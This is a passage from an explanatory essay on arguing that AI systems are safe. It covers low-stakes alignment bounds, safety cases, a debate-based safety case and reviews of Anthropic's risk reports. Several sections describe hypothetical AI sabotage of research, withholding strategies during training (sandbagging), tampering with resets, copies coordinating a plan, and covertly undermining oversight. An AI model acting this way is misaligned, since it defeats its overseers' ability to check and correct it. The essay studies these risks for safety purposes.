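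Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, gives a mathematical version of part of this idea in *low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. People then care only about the AI's average behaviour over periods longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. They don't have to foresee every new situation, because if the AI handles one badly, the losses will be limited and the AI will improve as developers retrain it on what happened.

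Let *T* be the number of decisions the AI makes. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the final outcome if the AI decides well from then on, and let *k* be the number of decisions it makes before retraining can take account of a given one. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an AI that is already aligned, below a constant multiple of

ρ × *k* × √*T*.

Suppose ρ is 10 euros, *k* is 100 and the constant is 1. Over a million decisions, the limit on the loss is 1 million euros, or 1 euro per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the limit is 10 million euros, or 10 cents per decision. The limit per decision keeps shrinking for as long as the AI runs.

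Christiano divides the total loss into the losses from individual decisions, then applies a standard theorem about learning from a stream of cases. The theorem applies only if the learning problem is convex, which roughly means that an algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, and Christiano expects a similar limit on the loss to hold for networks but doesn't prove it. The argument also assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision is, which nobody has.

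The low-stakes assumption is also demanding, because it requires that AI systems can't seize control or corrupt their own training before developers respond. If one decision could cause a catastrophe, ρ would be so large that the limit would be useless. Christiano uses the assumption to separate the problem of giving AI a good objective from the problem of preventing sudden catastrophes, and he doesn't claim that the real world is low-stakes. In some settings, engineers can make the assumption more realistic, for example with a gate that limits the harm any one decision can do.

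In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also declines to make a claim about the whole future. For Carlsmith, solving the problem means building superintelligent AI agents, becoming able to use their main abilities safely, and gaining access to the main benefits. Such agents would be far better than any human expert at nearly every mental task. People must also avoid losing control to "rogue" AI systems, which seek power in ways that neither their designers nor their users intended.

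This definition requires neither an AI that completely shares human values nor permanent safety, which Carlsmith regards as an attempt to control the future too tightly. It doesn't even guarantee safety for the next few decades, because one developer might succeed when another developer's rogue AI was already loose.

Carlsmith thinks the most important benefit would be help with the transition to more advanced AI. A safe superintelligence could help people design its successor, or tell them that it couldn't find a safe way. If it failed despite trying its hardest, people planning now would not have done better. This is a good reason not to demand that today's researchers solve every later problem. But Carlsmith accepts that solving the problem in this sense is far from enough to keep people in control.

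### A chain of safe steps

A series of safe steps can lead to an unsafe future, even if nobody misjudges any of them. Christiano gives the example of a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. No AI could take over suddenly, but the situation could still get steadily worse if people didn't understand what each small change was doing. Retraining wouldn't help, because people have to recognise a bad decision before they can train an AI not to repeat it.

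The same thing could happen with changes that people choose. Carlsmith's definition of losing control excludes power that people hand over voluntarily. Suppose the islanders let an AI schedule the generator, then maintain it, then choose its replacement, then manage the island's budget. Each change saves money, and the islanders could reverse it within a year, but they see no reason to. After thirty years, nobody on the island knows how to do these jobs. No single step counted as a loss of control, but the islanders are now helpless if the AI goes rogue. Carlsmith describes an extreme case of this danger, in which people have handed over nearly all of civilisation's key functions before AI systems start to go rogue.

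The spending gate works because it compares total spending with a fixed limit. A rule that no single payment may exceed 10 euros would not limit the total. Similarly, a rule could require each new AI system to leave people at least 95% as able to understand and stop it as they were with the previous one. Their ability could still fall to 60% of its original level after ten steps, and to 8% after fifty. A better rule would require that people's ability never fall below its original level. That would be an invariant, so it would hold forever if every step preserved it.

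Nobody knows how to state this invariant precisely. It would need a measure of people's ability to understand and stop AI systems, and that measure would have to cover ways of losing the ability that nobody has thought of. People may also be unable to maintain the invariant without help, since Carlsmith thinks it could soon become hard for them to understand the choices AI systems make on their behalf. Trusted AI systems could help people judge the next generation, but each judgement would then depend on the honesty and competence of the previous generation. Unless the chance of a mistake kept shrinking with each generation, the risk would add up as it did for the monthly renewals.

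## What can stand in place of a proof?

Even a narrowed claim has parts that no proof covers, such as whether the island's fuses limit demand, or whether people could still stop an AI they have come to depend on. Somebody has to decide whether the system may run despite these doubts. In several dangerous industries, that decision rests on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began to require safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind has committed to writing safety cases for future models that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to writing similar documents.

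### The parts of a safety case

Imagine that the island's engineers want to let the AI run the grid for a year. Their main claim is that the island will have no blackout in that time. They also state the context, which includes the 100 MW generator, the battery, and 10,000 homes with 10 kW fuses. They then break the main claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each:

- The AI's rule keeps the battery from running out if demand stays within 100 MW. The evidence is the barrier proof.
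- Demand stays within 100 MW. An electrician has inspected the fuses.
- The battery's meter is never wrong by more than 5 MWh. The engineers test it every month.

The proof is only one of three pieces of evidence. The engineers also need an argument that the smaller claims are enough. In Buhl and colleagues' notation, anyone who splits a claim into smaller ones has to defend a side-claim that the smaller ones together establish the original, unless this follows by logic alone. For the island, the side-claim is that nothing else can cause a blackout. It is false if a ship's anchor could cut the cable between the power station and the town.

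A defeater is a possible fact that would undermine the case if true. "Somebody has wired a workshop around its fuse" is a defeater for the second claim. The engineers can rule it out with more evidence, change the design so it no longer matters, or accept it openly as a remaining risk.

### Searching for reasons to be wrong

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway.

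*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, presents a method designed to make such failures less likely. Its users first build a positive case, in which evidence supports the main claim through steps that are deductively valid wherever possible. They may use only five kinds of step, each with strict conditions. They then build a negative case by searching systematically for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and trying to resolve them. They record any doubts that remain, and someone has to accept these before the case is complete.

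The search can include whole counter-cases, which are arguments for the opposite conclusion. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) recommends them as a way to reduce confirmation bias. Investigators believe the Nimrod fire began when fuel reached something hot. A team told to argue that the aircraft would catch fire would probably have started by looking for places where that could happen.

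A safety case helps with forgotten cases because it makes hidden assumptions explicit. The model of the spending gate left out fees without stating that assumption, so reviewers had no claim to challenge. A safety case for the gate would need the side-claim that money can leave the account only through recorded payments, and a reader who knows about bank fees might object to it.

But assessors can't show that the search is finished. Bloomfield and Rushby want a case to be indefeasible, which means that no new information would overturn its conclusion. In practice, assessors can only say that they can't think of any such information. Two teams could compare separate lists of defeaters, as with the hazards for the island grid, but both might miss the same ones.

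New defeaters also appear as the world changes. A safety case that depends on every home having a fuse may be sound until somebody builds a ferry terminal with its own connection to the grid. In established safety practice, engineers therefore use and revise the case throughout a system's life. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment because their writers tend to justify a finished system at deployment and rarely use the case to guide its design.

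### A case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, sketched a safety case for an AI that does AI research inside a company. They asked what a developer would have to show if the AI could cause serious harm and safety therefore depended on its not trying to. The main danger they considered is sabotage, such as producing false results that make a dangerous successor look safe.

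The agent works in an offline data centre. Researchers send it questions, and it runs for perhaps 12 hours before sending back a paper. In that time it does one or two weeks of human work. The researchers then reset the data centre. A second copy of the AI answers questions directly but can't run code, and it needs its own similar safety case.

People may be unable to tell whether the agent's paper is right, so they train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and the argument narrows to a small question that a human judge, or an AI imitating one, can decide. The winner gets the reward. In Buhl and colleagues' version, one system breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other estimates the probability of each. If the rules are right, neither system can earn more reward by being dishonest.

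The safety case has four main claims, and each depends on a different mixture of theory, testing and assumption.

| Claim | Theorems and calculations | Experiments and checks | Assumptions and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as possible | A proof that good debaters can exist without unrealistic computing power | Further training brings little improvement | The agent isn't holding back winning strategies |
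| An agent that debates this well is nearly always right | A proof that debate gives almost the same answers as examining every possible argument | Trial debates that test the human judges, and tests of the AI that imitates them | Small changes in the estimated probabilities don't change the answer |
| The error rate stays low while the agent is in use | Limits on losses when training continues | Checks that retraining is frequent and reaches every copy | Nobody, including the agent, switches the retraining off |
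| Errors at that rate can't cause a disaster | The chance of enough errors in one run | Expert analysis of possible attacks | Runs are isolated, the data centre is secure, and the AI is not extremely superhuman |

The proof in the second row has to deal with obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater may make an argument so long and tangled that neither side can find the flaw, even though both know there is one. Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a debate method in June 2025 that avoids this problem if the stability assumption in the table's last column holds. If it fails for some question, the method should return no answer, which is safe but useless.

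The largest gap is in the first row. An agent that never tries a winning counterargument never gets rewarded for it, so training can't teach the agent to use it. The agent could hide a strategy from its developers by not exploring it. Buhl and colleagues need a guarantee that this hasn't happened, and they say nobody yet knows how to get one. They also leave the evidence blank for two other claims, including the stability assumption. In experiments, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters could see information that the judges couldn't, but researchers have not found the same benefit when debaters and judges had similar information. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques".

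Even with every gap filled, the calculation about sabotage would cover only one run. In an invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions in 12 hours, on average at most 0.1% of its actions are harmful errors that the training misses, and sabotage requires ten such errors. If errors occur independently, the chance of ten or more in one run is about 1 in 9 million. But the errors may not be independent. An agent could have the same 0.1% average by making ten errors in one run out of ten and none in the others, so the chance of sabotage in a run could be as high as 10%.

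The reset between runs is supposed to stop the agent from spreading sabotage across several runs. Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that copies of the same system might settle on the same plan without communicating.

The number of errors needed for sabotage can also fall, because the continued training that keeps the agent honest may make it more capable. If a more capable agent could do the same damage with three errors, the chance of sabotage per run would rise from 1 in 9 million to about 8%, even if the errors were independent. The safety case therefore stops holding when the agent reaches a certain level of ability, which could be years or a few training runs away, so a fixed expiry date makes little sense. The case also relies on Christiano's low-stakes assumption, which Buhl and colleagues don't expect to hold for the most dangerous systems.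 They hope that early systems in careful settings could do the research needed to make later ones safe.

### Numbers for an argument

Assessors could estimate their confidence in a whole safety case by multiplying their confidence in each step, but the result depends on how finely the writers divide the argument. If the assessors are 95% sure of each of the four main claims about debate, they get 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If the writers instead divide each claim into five parts and the assessors are 95% sure of every part, they get 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, for the same argument.

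Multiplying the percentages is correct only if the claims are independent, or if each percentage assumes that the earlier claims are true. Without either condition, the probability that four claims at 95% are all true could be anywhere from 80% to 95%. For twenty claims, the range is 0% to 95%.

Buhl and colleagues suggest combining debate with other evidence, such as tests of the model's behaviour and studies of its internal workings, so that a flaw in one argument matters less. But multiplying the chances that each argument is wrong understates the risk if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of three arguments has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. Now suppose each still has a 10% chance of being wrong, but there is a 5% chance that the AI can recognise and deceive all its examiners, which would make all three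 wrong. The chance that all three are wrong is then at least 5%, which is at least 50 times as high.

In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence and showed that they can give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby expect their method to avoid these problems because it calculates a probability only after the argument has passed the logical checks. Even so, they say the resulting figures mean little in absolute terms and are useful only for comparisons, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains. A developer might use them to find the weakest part of a case, but shouldn't use them to tell a regulator that a model is 97% safe.

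Another approach counts defeaters. If the writers have found ten and resolved nine, they report a "Baconian probability" of 9|10. This isn't a 90% probability of safety, because the tenth defeater may be fatal and the count leaves out any that nobody has found. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that resolving a defeater should increase confidence, but the method doesn't define by how much. The 19 practitioners interviewed for the paper mostly relied on peer review, defeaters and checklists, and had doubts about numerical methods.

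None of these numbers solves the problem that Ord and colleagues raised about flawed arguments. Someone still has to estimate the chance that the argument as a whole is unsound, including the chance that its list of claims is incomplete.

### A case that relied on weakness

Anthropic has published several arguments that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed them. Together, the arguments and reviews show how the case for low risk changes as models improve.

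In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. One of its three general claims was that the model was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. The reviewers thought the model might be misaligned, meaning that it had aims its developers didn't intend, in ways Anthropic's tests would not reveal, but they considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited. Their agreement covered other models only within a scope Anthropic had stated.

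Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found problems with a staff survey used as evidence, including its small sample and a missing answer that Anthropic had counted as a no. The reviewers would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if they had only the report to go on, but they accepted it because of other evidence, such as METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

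By August 2026, Anthropic's argument about misalignment had a different basis. Its *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims, and the first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without getting caught. Several later claims depend on this one. Anthropic had not observed severe, widespread misalignment in its models, but that is reassuring only if the models couldn't have hidden it. If the first claim is wrong, several arguments fail together, as with the 5% chance of deception in the example above.

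The seventh claim is that "threat modeling is sufficient". Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could lead to a catastrophe, from sabotaging safety research to influencing governments, and has to argue that the list omits nothing important. A forgotten case would defeat this side-claim. Anthropic also acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

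In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but more because the models' capabilities were limited than because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

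METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a November review of another part of the same report, was written with access to much more private information. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

The reviewers could reasonably accept these conclusions without accepting the arguments for them. If a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, it is safe for now whatever its aims are. But this reason for confidence disappears as developers make their models more capable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims, a 1% chance that it is capable enough to act on them successfully if nobody stops it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail. If we treat these as independent, the risk is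 0.05%. If its successor has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the risk is 2.5%, 50 times as high, even if the other two probabilities stay the same. The safeguards would probably become less reliable too, since a more capable model is harder to monitor.

A lasting claim therefore needs support that, like the proof about the spending gate, doesn't weaken as the AI gets stronger. An argument that a model has good aims might also provide such support, if training preserved those aims in every successor. But METR found this kind of argument the less convincing part of Anthropic's case, and Buhl and colleagues can't yet complete one.

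### If nobody can make the case

People who agree that the evidence is inadequate still disagree about what developers should do. Max Tegmark thinks they should wait. In 2025 he asked companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a very powerful AI before building one. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, one of the physicists who considered before the first nuclear test whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. This standard is less formal than the proofs that Tegmark and Omohundro asked for in 2023.

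Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that full verification is impossible because whatever checks a system, whether a person or a program, would itself need checking. Verification can increase our confidence but never make it complete. He also holds that nobody should develop such AI without proof that people can control it, which, together with his first claim, amounts to a permanent ban.

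MIRI's researchers support a similar policy for a different reason. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like today's understanding and methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Unlike Yampolskiy's objection, theirs could in principle stop applying if the methods improved enough.

Waiting is attractive because a delay is temporary, while extinction is permanent. Suppose civilisation would otherwise last another 1,000 years, and we count every year equally. A 1% chance of extinction now would mean losing 10 years on average, the same as a 10-year delay if those years were lost completely. We would lose much less than that in a delay, because life would go on without the new AI, though some people would die of diseases that it might have cured. This argument doesn't depend on showing that AI is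 likely to be dangerous, but it does depend on the delay reducing the risk. A delay may not do so if less careful developers carry on or if nobody uses the time to learn anything.

A numerical bound would also need its own safety case. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would barely react. The earlier calculation about the atmosphere was right, but it too depended on someone including every reaction that mattered. Yampolskiy is right that every check relies on something unchecked, but this applies to seL4 and CompCert as well, and the remaining doubt about them is small. His argument that certainty is impossible therefore doesn't establish how large the doubt about an AI would be.

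Defenders of a lower standard can also argue that no other technology has to come with proof about an unlimited future. Even aviation authorities accept a small rate of failure. The nearest thing to an exception may be the American standard for a planned nuclear waste store under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which, as revised in 2008, limits radiation doses for a million years. But it requires only a "reasonable expectation" of meeting those limits, on the ground that absolute proof is impossible. It also excludes changes in society, human biology and technology from the applicant's predictions, and so leaves out most of what makes a future open-ended.

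This is a good argument against demanding proof, but it gives little reason to treat AI like other technologies. An AI could adapt to the people guarding it or design its own successor, which buried waste can't do. Bridges became safe partly because engineers could study the ones that fell down. If the first serious failure of an AI could be permanent, people might not get the chance to learn from it, so developers need good evidence of safety beforehand, even if that evidence falls short of proof.

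The other answer is to accept the best argument available, deploy carefully and keep revising. Its defenders can point out that much of what we know about misaligned AI comes from studying real models. They also worry about who would lead if careful developers stopped. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to Nathan Calvin. Calvin had criticised Anthropic for abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and wrote that a company can do far more to raise the industry's standards if it is at the frontier.

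Flexibility is valuable when a rule turns out to be badly designed. But a company that judges its own argument, and profits from finding it good enough, has the same incentive as the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case. Revision also works only if people find mistakes while they can still correct them. METR's doubt that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk is therefore a more serious criticism than a disagreement about how high the risk was in July.

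Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that even the debate about checking safety cases is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months, because AI might suddenly speed up its own development. Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, testing many hypotheses and publishing as much of the evidence as possible, so that the industry can eventually agree on standards and enforce them. In the meantime, companies should slow down when they need to. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some training to improve safety after recent incidents.

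If a safety case relies on a model's weakness, the developer could at least name in advance the abilities that would defeat it, have outsiders test for them, and agree to stop training if they appear before it has a different argument. The developer would not have to prove anything about the far future. The commitment Anthropic gave up was of this general kind, and such a commitment offers little assurance if the company can drop it on its own.
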